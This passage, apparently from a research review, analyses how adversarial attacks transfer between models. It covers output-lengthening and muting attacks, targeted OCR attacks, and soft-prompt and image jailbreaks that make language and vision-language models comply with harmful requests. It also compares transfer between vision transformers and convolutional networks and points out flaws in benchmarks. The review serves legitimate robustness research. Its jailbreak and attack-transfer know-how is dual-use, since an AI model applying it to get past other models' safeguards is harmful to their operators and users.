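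The evidence for method transfer is stronger. Suppressing the end token worked on recurrent captioning models, and it worked again when rerun on vision-language models with very different decoders. The size of the effect varied, as the results for BLIP and InstructBLIP show. Forcing the end token worked on every Whisper model that Raina and colleagues attacked, but they did not try it on other families of recognisers.

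Adversarial images that lengthen one model's output transfer unevenly to other models. Images that Gao and colleagues computed on BLIP increased the length of MiniGPT-4's descriptions from 45 tokens to 229, but images computed on BLIP-2 increased BLIP's only from 10 tokens to 14.5. Fu and colleagues tested LingoLoop images computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the average output rose from 195 tokens to 357. Random noise alone raised it to 231, so part of that increase did not depend on the attack. The decoders all end their text with an end-of-sequence token, but the pixels that suppress this token depend on the model.

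### Why destroying text is easier than steering it

An attacker can spoil a text of n tokens by changing just one of them, but to produce a chosen text, the attacker has to make the right token rank first at all n positions. If an attack succeeds at each position with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it produces the full target 36% of the time for 20 tokens, but only 0.6% of the time for 100. This would be true of any model with a long output, whether or not it writes token by token.

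Muting Whisper supports this explanation. Its attack was targeted, because it aimed for an empty transcript, and it succeeded more than 97% of the time. It had to force only one token, after which the decoder stopped. The targeted attacks on TrOCR changed one token but had to preserve all the others, and the best of them succeeded on 25.7% of lines. The comparison is rough, because Raina and colleagues could add a separate sound, while Beerens and Higham had to make tiny changes to the writing itself.

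In the DeepSeek-OCR study, the measure of success made steering even harder. Suppose an attacker wants to change 4 characters on a page of 4,000. The original output has a similarity of 0.999 to the target, a gap of 0.001. Sun and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if it reduces the initial gap by 95%, here to 0.00005. A single wrong character leaves a gap of 0.00025, so only a perfect copy of the target would count. The attacker also gets little guidance from the similarity score, because it barely changes when one of the four characters comes out right. An untargeted attack, by contrast, can make progress with any error on the page.

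An attacker can sometimes control the content of a long output. Raina and colleagues cite earlier attacks that made speech recognisers such as DeepSpeech produce a chosen transcript. DeepSpeech uses CTC, so it does not write its output token by token. If such attacks work much better on CTC models than on token-by-token decoders under equal conditions, then decoding token by token must itself make the output harder to control.

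The decoder probably adds some vulnerability, because every changed token alters the context for the rest of the text and the decoder's knowledge of language favours some targets over others. That knowledge should make it easier for an attacker to produce a fluent replacement, such as "now" for "not", and harder to produce a random string or an unusual account number. A CRNN would have less of this preference.

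The number of positions and the need to preserve the rest of the text probably explain most of the gap, and the decoder probably adds to it. An experimenter could measure the decoder's contribution by training a CTC output layer and a token-by-token decoder on the same encoder and the same handwriting, then attacking both to produce the same altered lines within the same perturbation budget. If the decoder matters, the attack's success rate should fall faster against it than against the CTC model as the target lines become less fluent.

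## The case that attacks carry over only when internal representations line up

Two models can learn the same features from the same data and still store them differently. A direction that encodes a closed loop in one encoder's vectors may encode nothing recognisable in another's. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack on a model's internal vectors therefore works only on other models that arrange their vectors in the same way, whereas an attack on the input can work on other models because they all receive the same input.

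A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. The researchers wanted to explain why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between vision-language models, although adversarial images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

### Changing the input or changing the vectors

Let φ(x) be a network's representation of input x, a vector of H numbers, and let w be the weights that turn this vector into the output:

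f(x) = w · φ(x)

A data-space attack changes the input, so the output becomes w · φ(x + δ). A representation-space attack leaves the input alone and adds the perturbation to the vector:

w · (φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · δ

Beerens and Higham's attacks on TrOCR were data-space attacks because they changed pixels. A representation-space attack on TrOCR would instead add numbers to the encoder's 576 patch vectors before they reach the decoder. Someone who can only submit images can't do that directly.

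### Two networks that compute the same function

Call the network above A. Gupta and colleagues construct a network B that mixes A's internal numbers with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts the output weights to compensate:

φ_B(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w_B = Qᵀ w

B's output is the same as A's, because w_B · φ_B(x) = w · QQ⁻¹ φ(x) = w · φ(x). This holds for every input, including altered ones, so a data-space attack computed on A changes B's output by the same amount. But if the attacker adds the same δ to both representations, A's output changes by w · δ and B's by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means B has the same output weights as A.

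For example, suppose model A has weights w = (2, 0) and represents an image as (1, 3), so its output is 2. Model B rotates that representation 90 degrees clockwise to (3, −1) and has weights (0, −2), so its output is also 2. Adding (−1, 0) to A's representation reduces A's output to 0, but adding it to B's representation gives (2, −1) and leaves B's output at 2.

The proof gives a clear reason for internal attacks to fail, but it assumes that input attacks transfer. A and B are built to agree on every altered image, whereas real models agree mainly on ordinary ones. Input attacks often fail between real models, as they usually did from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer. Something else, such as shared features, must explain why some input attacks transfer and others don't.

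### How much damage survives a random rotation

Within an L2 budget of e, the most damaging perturbation of A's representation points along w. It changes A's output by e · ‖w‖ and B's by e · w · (Qw) / ‖w‖. Dividing the second by the first gives the transfer ratio, the share of the damage that carries over:

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. This is the same cosine between gradients that governs transfer at the pixels, now measured inside the networks. A and B have identical gradients at the pixels, so the cosine there is 1.

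If Q is a random rotation or reflection, Qw points in a random direction, and R, like the cosine between any two random directions, has a typical size of 1/√H. Its average absolute value and the chance of a large value are

average |R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2 · exp( −(H − 1) t² / 2 )

With 768 dimensions, a common size for transformers, the average is √(2 / 2,413) ≈ 0.029. The probability of a ratio of at least 0.2 is below one in two million, because the exponent is −767 × 0.04 / 2 = −15.34.

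| Dimensions | Average share of damage, ignoring sign | Upper limit on the chance of a share of 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.058 | 4.4% |
| 768 | 0.029 | 4 in 10 million |
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 4 in 10²⁷ |

Only the chance of a large ratio falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, although Gupta and colleagues describe the harm itself that way. The average falls with the square root, so four times as many dimensions only halve it. The sign of R is also random, so for half of all rotations the perturbation moves B's output in the opposite direction from A's.

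Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. A more realistic case is a network whose internal units have been reordered, along with the weights applied to their outputs. The reordered network computes the same function, and if its output weights average zero, a random reordering gives a typical ratio of 1/√(H − 1), almost the same as a rotation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that shuffling a model's weights in this way might serve as a defence, but it would not protect against altered images, because the shuffled model responds to every image exactly as before.

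### Experiments on classifiers and language models

To test the distinction, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class, adding it either to the pixels or to the output of one layer. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the one used to compute them, or slightly less well. The internal perturbations mostly failed on the other networks, except for some at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much.

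The pixel perturbations had L∞ budgets of 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget let each pixel change by about 64 of 255 steps, enough to add visible traces of the target class. The pixel result is therefore weak evidence about faint perturbations like those that fooled TrOCR. The failure of the internal attacks is more informative because it shows that sharing a design and training images was not enough to align the networks' representations. Computing an attack on up to seven networks at once didn't help either, perhaps because the gradients inside separately trained networks have almost nothing in common.

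For language models, the internal attack used soft prompts, which are vectors inserted among a model's word vectors and need not match any actual word. Gupta and colleagues optimised 80 such vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then inserted them into other models with the same number of dimensions. They tested eight models in three size groups, five times each. The soft prompts rarely made the other models' answers more harmful. Their effectiveness also varied widely on the models they were optimised on, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation of the experiment.

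Harmless soft prompts fail in the same way. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, optimised prompts to draw facts such as birthplaces from two language models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both with 768 dimensions. Prompts optimised for the model being tested gave 50.6% correct answers on BERT and 46.2% on RoBERTa, but prompts copied from the other model gave only about 0.1%. Wu and colleagues then described each prompt vector by its similarity to 8,192 tokens in both models' vocabularies, and searched the target model for a vector with the same similarities. These translated prompts worked far better than the copies.

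Translation also works for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes fitting a linear map between two Llama models' token vectors and using it to move steering vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The moved vectors usually had similar effects to the originals. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a vector that changes the language of the answer could be moved between two Gemma models in a similar way. These results support the proof's premise that models can hold similar content in arrangements related by a matrix. If Q is known, adding Q⁻¹δ to B's representation does the same damage as adding δ to A's. But a black-box attacker can't fit the matrix, because that requires access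 to the target's internal vectors.

### What the similarity scores measure

Gupta and colleagues then looked for models between which internal attacks should transfer. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets for up to 800 steps each and saved it every 200 steps, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts now transferred consistently, and many were as effective on the target model as on the source.

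To measure how well the representations lined up, they gave each pair of models the same 100 texts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' vectors for text i, the average cosine similarity is

average over i of (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ · ‖bᵢ‖)

It was above 0.9 for every pair of fine-tuned variants and below 0.05 for pairs of unrelated models.

They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models relate the inputs to one another. For each model, one computes the dot product of every pair of its vectors and arranges the results in a matrix, K for one model and L for the other. After centring both matrices to remove the effect of the average vector,

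CKA = Tr(KL) / √( Tr(KK) · Tr(LL) )

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, rotating one model's vectors does not change it, because rotation leaves all the dot products the same.

CKA therefore cannot detect the misalignment in the proof. If Q is a rotation, networks A and B have a CKA of exactly 1, yet an internal attack on one would do little to the other. Similarly, among the language models, fine-tuned variants scored above 0.99, but some pairs of unrelated models also scored as high as 0.99. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), CKA can detect similarity between networks that differ only in their random seed, which several other measures miss. The ten ResNet-18 classifiers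 differed only in their random seed, but internal attacks seldom transferred between them.

The CKA formula in Gupta and colleagues' paper also lacks the centring step. If they computed CKA without it, a large average vector in each model could alone bring the score close to 1. The average cosine is a better guide to whether internal attacks will transfer, though it can only compare models with the same number of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues call both measures heuristic.

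### Shared weights and shared design

If internal alignment matters, two models that start from the same pretrained weights should share more weaknesses than two that share only a design. Fine-tuning starts from one arrangement of the vectors and may change it little, whereas separate training can produce any of many equivalent arrangements. The results of internal attacks on the Llama variants and the ResNet-18 classifiers fit this prediction. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* reports partial transfer only between near-copies of the same model, which also fits.

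*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* offers a more practical test by attacking pixels. It compares 60 detectors that classify face images as real or manipulated. The detectors combine six backbones (the networks that process the image), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. The paper uses two attacks, both of which could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, while CW-EOT is a Carlini-Wagner attack computed over many slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the attack success rate with the other properties held fixed.

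| Property shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Belonging to the same model family mattered least or nearly least for transfer, which is evidence against a broad weakness in transformers. But the backbone figure does not isolate the effect of shared weights, because it includes pairs that have the same backbone but different pretraining.

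The published averages can be used to roughly separate the effect of shared pretraining from that of a shared backbone. Under AutoAttack, attacks between detectors with different pretraining succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time on average. One in six of these pairs had the same backbone, so even if all the successes came from those pairs, they averaged at most about 18%. Pairs with the same backbone averaged at least 21% overall, so those that also had the same pretraining, and presumably started from the same weights, averaged at least about 24%. The real gap is probably wider, since some of the successes between detectors with different pretraining must have come from pairs with different backbones.

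Under CW-EOT, shared weights cannot explain the whole effect of pretraining. Of the 870 matched comparisons behind that figure, 750 involve different backbones, which cannot start from the same weights. Even if the other 120 had shown the largest possible effect, 100 points, the 750 would still average more than 8 points. Models that share pretraining images but not starting weights therefore also share weaknesses, as the shared-features explanation predicts. The difference between the attacks may arise because averaging over altered copies removes details specific to one network. Each configuration was trained only once, so it is unclear how much these results depend on chance differences in training.

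For TrOCR, the prediction depends on how far fine-tuning moved its encoder from DeiT. The Llama variants had at most 800 steps of further training, far less than TrOCR's encoder had. The average cosine between DeiT's and TrOCR's vectors for the same images would show how much of DeiT's representation remains.

### Is an image an input or an internal perturbation?

To explain the failed image jailbreaks, Gupta and colleagues treat an image shown to a vision-language model as a representation-space attack. This is the weakest step in their argument, because an image is an input and every model receives the same pixels. They reason that text is the language model's natural input, so an image affects it like signals from an implant in a human brain. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, gives a more specific reason. Text enters through a shared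 tokenizer with a fixed set of tokens, but each model has its own image connector. According to the paper, transfer fails because these connectors turn the same change to an image into orthogonal vectors in different models.

The original proof shows that attacks can transfer even when they shift two networks' representations in nearly orthogonal directions. When an attacker alters the input of networks A and B, A's representation shifts by some vector v and B's by Q⁻¹v. If Q is a random rotation in 768 dimensions, the two shifts are nearly orthogonal, yet both outputs change by the same amount because B's weights compensate for the rotation. A language model trained together with its connector could compensate too. Transfer would fail only if the model compensated for ordinary images but not for adversarial changes. That is plausible, since training contains few such changes, but image classifiers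 are also trained on few of them, and adversarial images do transfer between classifiers.

The connector plays a larger role in the experiments than in the proof. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that several vision-language models computed for 100 small photographs. Just after the connector, no two models had similar vectors, but in the last layer, models with the same language model did. When the researchers optimised a perturbation of the vectors after the connector, it transferred. This suggests that the connector is the obstacle, but it does not give an attacker a usable image, because the target's connector would turn an image made on the source model into different vectors. A cleaner test would join one vision encoder to one language model, keep both fixed, and train several connectors that differ only in their random seed. If image attacks failed to transfer between these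 models, the connector would have to be the cause.

Text attacks on the same kind of model did transfer. Gupta and colleagues used 16 models from Prismatic, a collection that combines various vision encoders and language models. They optimised a string of tokens on two models at a time, added it to harmful requests without any image, and tested it on the other 14. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across those models, and tended to be higher on models with the same language model as the source. The vision encoder made little difference, as one would expect with no image to encode.

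The wide range suggests that alignment matters for text attacks too. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured the similarity of 20 language models by how often they agreed on which harmless prompts are each other's nearest neighbours. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all the most similar pairs, but also between some dissimilar ones. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers made the two more similar, and jailbreaks computed on the imitator then worked better on the original. This similarity is not the alignment that the proof requires, because rotating a model's representations does not change which prompts are nearest neighbours. The results may be closer to evidence that the models had learned the same features.

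The models in the text experiment do not all share a tokenizer either. Gemma and Llama divide text into different tokens, and each language model has its own table for converting tokens into vectors. A clearer difference between text and images is that a text attacker can only choose from a finite set of tokens, whose vectors the model has learned to use. Chameleon, a family of models that also converts images into tokens, provides a partial test. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found that images optimised on one model still did not transfer to others. Many of the images also stopped working on the source model once the researchers removed the approximation they had used to compute gradients, so the failure to transfer may have had little to do with whether the models' representations line up. Gupta and colleagues suspect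 that Chameleon models represent images too differently from one another for the attacks to transfer, but their experiments cover only models with a separate vision encoder and connector.

Some image attacks transfer, including to commercial models. Gupta and colleagues point out that earlier successes often had easier or different goals, such as getting one particular output instead of compliance with any harmful request. But *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a universal attack that transfers after the researchers restricted the image patterns and relaxed the wording the attack had to produce. They attribute the earlier failures to perturbations that fitted one source model too closely. This explanation can treat the image simply as an input.

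## Do attacks cross between vision transformers and convolutional networks?

Image classifiers offer the clearest test of whether architecture limits transfer, because researchers can give a transformer and a convolutional network the same task and photographs, leaving fewer other differences that could explain the result. In early experiments, attacks seldom transferred between the two architectures. Stronger attacks later transferred much more often with the same perturbation budget, so much of the apparent barrier was due to the weakness of the early attacks.

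### Transfer within and between families

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) compared vision transformers (ViT), ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). The BiT models are convolutional networks that, like the transformers, were first trained on a very large collection of photographs. For each pair of models, they used 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They attacked one model with FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack, which combines the gradient at each step with those of earlier steps, and recorded the highest of the three rates of transfer to the other model. The attacks could change each colour value by at most about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet.

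| Source and target | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/16 | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Smaller ResNet to larger ResNet | 87.2% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16 to smaller ResNet | 13.9% | 44.0% |
| Smaller ResNet to ViT-B/16 | 9.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-B/16 to BiT-50 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 to ViT-B/16 | 10.9% | 9.8% |
| Smaller ResNet to BiT-50 | 22.5% | 55.3% |
| BiT-50 to smaller ResNet | 7.0% | 24.7% |

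Attacks usually transferred between two ViTs or two ResNets and usually failed between a transformer and a convolutional network. But attacks crafted on BiT-50 rarely fooled a ResNet, although both are convolutional. On ImageNet, attacks crafted on a transformer fooled ResNet-50 more often than those crafted on BiT-50 did. Only 24.9% of ImageNet attacks transferred from BiT-50 even to a larger BiT model.

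Training data may explain part of this. In the CIFAR-10 tests, BiT-50 was a convolutional network like the ResNets but had the same pretraining as the transformers. Attacks made on ViT-B/16 fooled it about twice as often as attacks made on the smaller ResNet. On ImageNet, where the ResNets were trained on photographs more like BiT's pretraining data, the order reversed. The families also differ in size and accuracy, so this is only a rough comparison.

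Input size affected transfer about as much as architecture family did. ImageNet attacks computed on ViT-B/16 fooled the standard ViT-L/16 89.1% of the time. They fooled a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512 × 512 pixel images only 39.6% of the time, less often than they fooled ResNet-50. Resizing probably weakens the perturbation and changes how it lines up with the patches. An attack computed on the original DeiT could lose strength in the same way when TrOCR resizes the image.

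Even when the transfer rate is low, a single image can fool both models. Mahmood and colleagues also attacked a transformer and a BiT model together, using a weighted sum of their gradients. The system they attacked chose one of the two models at random for each image, so its error rate is roughly the average of the two models' error rates. On ImageNet the attack succeeded 91.8% of the time, which implies that at least about 84% of the images fooled both models. This can work even if the models share no weakness, because a perturbation has enough pixels to combine one pattern that fools the transformer with another that fools the convolutional network. An attacker without access to the target model can't compute the pattern that fools it.

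### Why transformers make better sources

Attacks from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 succeeded almost twice as often as attacks in the other direction. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) also found that FGSM attacks on publicly released ImageNet models transferred more easily from transformers to convolutional networks than the reverse. Attacks transferred best between models with similar structures, but with budgets of up to 0.1 per pixel (about 25 of 255 steps), attacks computed on transformers could fool convolutional networks more often than attacks computed on other convolutional networks.

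Their explanation concerns spatial frequency, which is how quickly a pattern changes across the image. Shao and colleagues computed a PGD perturbation for each model, split it by frequency and added only one part to the image. When the original perturbation was limited to 0.01 per pixel, a version of ResNet-50 had 59.0% accuracy with the low-frequency part and 3.3% with the high-frequency part. ViT-B/16 had 55.8% and 33.4%. The high-frequency part did far more damage to the convolutional network than to the transformer, which seems to rely less on fine patterns.

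Fine patterns may also be more specific to each model. If so, an attack on a transformer has to use broader patterns, which other models are more likely to share. But the frequency test applied each perturbation only to the model it was made on, so it does not show that the low-frequency part causes the transfer. Filtering the perturbation before applying it to the target model would test the explanation directly.

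Convolutional networks may also be easier to fool than transformers. Under a white-box PGD attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.001, ViT-B/16 kept 48.9% accuracy and the same ResNet-50 kept 28.2%. Steeper losses in convolutional networks could therefore produce the asymmetry even if transformers were no better as sources of attacks.

### Weak features or weak attacks?

Larger transformers classify images better, but attacks computed on them did not transfer better. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) asked in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* whether this was because the models' features were weak or because the attacks used those features badly.

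A vision transformer such as DeiT carries an extra vector, the class token, through its blocks alongside the patch vectors. Each block updates this token with information from the patches, and a final classifier reads only the last version. An ordinary attack therefore raises the loss at a single point. The method of Naseer's group, called self-ensemble, applies the same final classifier g to the class token after every block, so that one network of n blocks provides n classifiers:

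F_k(x) = g( f_k( … f₂( f₁(x) ) ) ), for k = 1 to n

The attack raises the sum of their losses. A perturbation that works at many depths is less likely to depend on details of the last few layers.

The early classifiers were inaccurate because training had fitted g only to the last class token. In the DeiT models, classifications from the first six blocks were almost never correct. The researchers added a small module after each block, called token refinement. It passes the class token through a linear layer, processes the patch vectors with a convolutional block and averages them, then adds the two results. They trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet.

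The table shows the results for momentum attacks computed on DeiT-B, with a budget of 16/255 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Target | Momentum attack | With self-ensemble | With token refinement too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 44.7% | 54.3% | 70.2% |
| BiT-50 | 37.0% | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| ViT-L | 57.5% | 70.4% | 81.3% |

The improvements also removed the disadvantage of larger source models. With the ordinary momentum attack, images made on the small DeiT-T fooled ViT-L 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for images made on the larger DeiT-B. With both additions, the DeiT-B images were more successful, at 81.3% compared with 79.1%, and on ResNet-152 they led by 16 points. The larger model must therefore have contained useful information that the ordinary attack did not use.

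The gap between convolutional and transformer targets also nearly closed. Images made on DeiT-B with the ordinary momentum attack fooled the four convolutional targets 45.4% of the time on average and the five transformers 65.4%. When the researchers added both methods and randomly resized the image at each step, the averages rose to 85.2% and 88.8%. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because the attack's success rate on a few transformers was already close to 100%.

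Naseer and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer poorly from transformers only because the attacks are inadequate. Their results support most of this, but token refinement also changes the source model. The convolutional block used in token refinement may have made the gradients more like those of a convolutional network, and the extra training may have smoothed the loss. Replacing that block with one without convolution would help separate these effects.

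The benefit of self-ensemble also depends on the source model. Wei and colleagues retested it without refinement on four transformers, two of which have few or no class tokens. The average success rate against convolutional networks rose only from 14.2% to 15.0%, and against other transformers from 26.2% to 32.2%.

### What ignoring attention reveals

The method that Wei and colleagues proposed treats the attention weights as constants when it computes the gradient. In an attention layer with weights A and values V, a small change to the image changes the output Z in two ways:

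dZ = A · dV + dA · V

The first term is the effect of changing the content that patches pass on, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention each patch receives. Their attack drops the second term.

The attack also perturbs a random 130 of the image's 196 patches at each step, which stops it from relying on one precise arrangement of changes. An added term rewards perturbations with a larger L2 norm, within the same L∞ budget. The table shows average success rates on other models when ViT-B/16 was the source.

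| Change to the attack | Other transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Random subset of patches | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| Larger L2 norm | 37.8% | 16.6% |
| No gradient through attention weights | 42.5% | 18.8% |
| All of these | 59.2% | 36.2% |

Ignoring how attention weights respond to faint perturbations improved transfer between transformers. If transformers shared a weakness in that response, ignoring it should have made transfer worse, so attention hijacking is an unlikely explanation for transfer between them in this setting. Attacks that aim at attention directly may behave differently.

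The gain may not be specific to attention, since it was proportionally larger on convolutional networks, which do not have these attention layers. Wei and colleagues also tested the Skip Gradient Method, an older technique that reduces the gradient through the processing layers and relies more on the connections that bypass them. Compared with repeated FGSM, it raised average success from 26.2% to 52.3% on transformers and from 14.2% to 31.7% on convolutional networks. Reducing the influence of a source model's complex layers seems to help in general.

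### Can similarity scores predict transfer?

Klause and Bunzel tested whether the similarity of two networks' internal representations, measured with CKA, can predict how well attacks transfer between them. They found no consistent correlation across the 20 convolutional networks and the attacks they tested. For example, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, small designs meant for mobile devices, were the most similar pair, but transfer between them was among the lowest. Restricting the score to layers at similar depths made no significant difference.

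Their decision tree seemed to do better, but only for some attacks. It predicted the success rates of targeted black-box attacks to within one percentage point in 96% of cases. For untargeted white-box attacks, its predictions were that close in 3.5% of cases, and its average squared error was a third larger than if it had always guessed the mean.

The similarity scores may not explain the tree's successful predictions. The tree also received the number of layers in each network, which could have let it identify individual networks and learn how easily each was usually fooled. The same pair of networks could also appear in the training data with one attack and in the test data with another that had almost the same success rate. Comparing the tree with one given only the layer counts would have shown how much the similarity scores added.

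Carlini-Wagner and several other attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on networks they had not been computed on, which is puzzling because attacks succeeded only about 87% of the time on their own source networks. The rates may therefore include errors with other causes, which would make any link to similarity hard to detect. The study also included no transformers, so it doesn't show whether a similarity score could predict transfer between vision transformers and convolutional networks.

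### How transfer rates get inflated

Studies that count every error, including those the target makes without an attack, can greatly overstate transfer. The models in Shao and colleagues' transfer tests misclassified between 16% and 31% of clean images. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues includes a classifier trained on attacked images, which was wrong 39.7% of the time under the weakest attack and less than 51% of the time under nearly all the others. Its error rate on clean images is probably close to 40%, so most of the errors counted as successful attacks would have occurred anyway.

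Mahmood and colleagues avoid this by using only images that both models classify correctly. But a target may also fail on some of these images after any disturbance of the same size, whatever its direction. Subtracting the error rate under random noise gives a better estimate of what the source model contributed:

gain from transfer = error rate under the transferred perturbation − error rate under random noise of equal size

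Suppose random noise causes errors on 12% of images and a transferred perturbation causes errors on 20%. The source model's gradient then accounts for 8 percentage points of the error rate. If a better attack reaches 28%, the published rate grows by two fifths, but the part due to transfer doubles to 16 points. Without the noise figure, a reader can misjudge both how much an attack transfers and how much a new method improves transfer.

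Random noise may not be an adequate control when comparing architectures. It contains many high frequencies, to which convolutional networks are especially sensitive, whereas a perturbation computed on a transformer may contain broader patterns. A perturbation computed on the same source model for a different photograph would have a similar texture without being fitted to the image. Comparing its effect with that of the fitted perturbation would show whether the attack exploits features the models detect in that image or just adds a pattern that disrupts them on most images.

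The choice of baseline can also make a method look better than it is. Averaged over four source transformers, the full attack of Wei and colleagues fooled convolutional networks 42.6% of the time, which is 28 percentage points better than repeated FGSM but only 7 points better than the simple momentum attack.

Attacks can also differ in computation and tuning. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation*, split each image into four blocks, resize them by random amounts and rotate two of them. Their attack averages the gradient over 20 of these copies at every step, whereas the standard random-resizing attack uses one. Success rises steadily with the number of copies, so some of the difference in success between the two attacks is due to extra computation. They also chose settings such as the largest rotation angle by comparing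 success rates on the target models, which an attacker without access to those models could not do.

The fairer comparison is with BSR, an earlier attack that shuffles and rotates blocks and also averages 20 copies. From ResNet-101 to ViT-B, success rose from 58.5% with BSR to 67.3% with the new method. From ViT-B to ResNet-101, it rose only from 74.7% to 75.3%.

### Which gains survive a common test

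Wang and colleagues provide the best check on published improvements. They ran more than a hundred attacks in one framework and compared most of the untargeted ones using the same ResNet-50 as the source model, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps. The table shows how often several of these attacks fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 and two transformers.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
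|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| With momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| With momentum and random resizing | 71.0% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 54.3% | 84.7% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, combines random image transformations with random perturbations when it computes the gradient. It fooled ViT twelve times as often as repeated FGSM did with the same models, photographs and budget. Errors caused by random noise alone could not plausibly explain the 83-point difference. The low rates in early studies are therefore a poor guide to how well the strongest attacks can transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer.

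Despite their published gains, several newer methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older attack that steadies the gradient by sampling points around the current image. VMI-FGSM fooled ViT 31.9% of the time, compared with 15.1% for AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts its momentum and step size. MaskBlock, which hides parts of the image, reached 17.0%, well below random resizing. Wang and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which left out relevant baselines.

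A perturbation computed on four convolutional networks at once fooled ViT 32.2% of the time. On ResNet-50 alone, a momentum attack did worse and BSR did much better. The four networks may share details that transformers lack, and averaging their gradients would not remove those details. Varying the image, as BSR does, may remove more of them.

The benchmark is less informative about attacks computed on transformers. The method of Wei and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 47.3% of the time and that of Naseer and colleagues 48.9%, but the two methods used different source models. The benchmark also includes no ordinary attack computed on ViT, so these figures do not show how much either method improves on one.

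Architecture still has some effect on transfer, even with better attacks. The tests by Liu and colleagues let us compare sources from each family on the same target. The table averages their results over all the sources in each family except the target.

| Target and attack | Convolutional sources | Transformer sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, random resizing | 62.7% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-101, component-wise transformation | 89.2% | 83.5% |
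| ViT-B, random resizing | 30.2% | 50.0% |
| ViT-B, component-wise transformation | 59.3% | 82.2% |

When ResNet-101 was the target, it made little difference whether the source was a transformer or a convolutional network, and the difference was even smaller with the stronger attack. When ViT-B was the target, transformers remained better sources by more than 20 points. This is the best evidence here that a shared transformer design helps, because the comparison does not depend on how easy the target is to fool. But it covers only one target of each kind, and the transformer sources may have shared training methods with ViT-B, not just attention.

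Architecture also seems to matter more when the attacker wants a particular label. The benchmark's targeted tests allowed 300 steps to craft each attack on ResNet-50. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, was the most successful of these attacks on ViT. It produced the chosen label 41.5% of the time on ViT and 80.5% on VGG-16. OPS caused some error on ViT in 90.6% of untargeted attacks but produced the chosen label there in only 13.0% of targeted ones.

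## Do attacks cross between text-reading systems?

Untargeted attacks sometimes transfer between text-reading systems, though ordinary noise or clutter could have caused some of the errors. Attacks meant to produce a chosen text seldom transfer. In the transfer experiments on classifiers, the source and target models mostly received the same photograph at about the same size. Text-reading systems differ much more in how they process an image before it reaches the neural network. For example, some turn every pixel black or white, while others shrink the page or cut it into tiles. A perturbation has to survive these steps before it can exploit any weakness that two networks share.

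### Tesseract as source and as target

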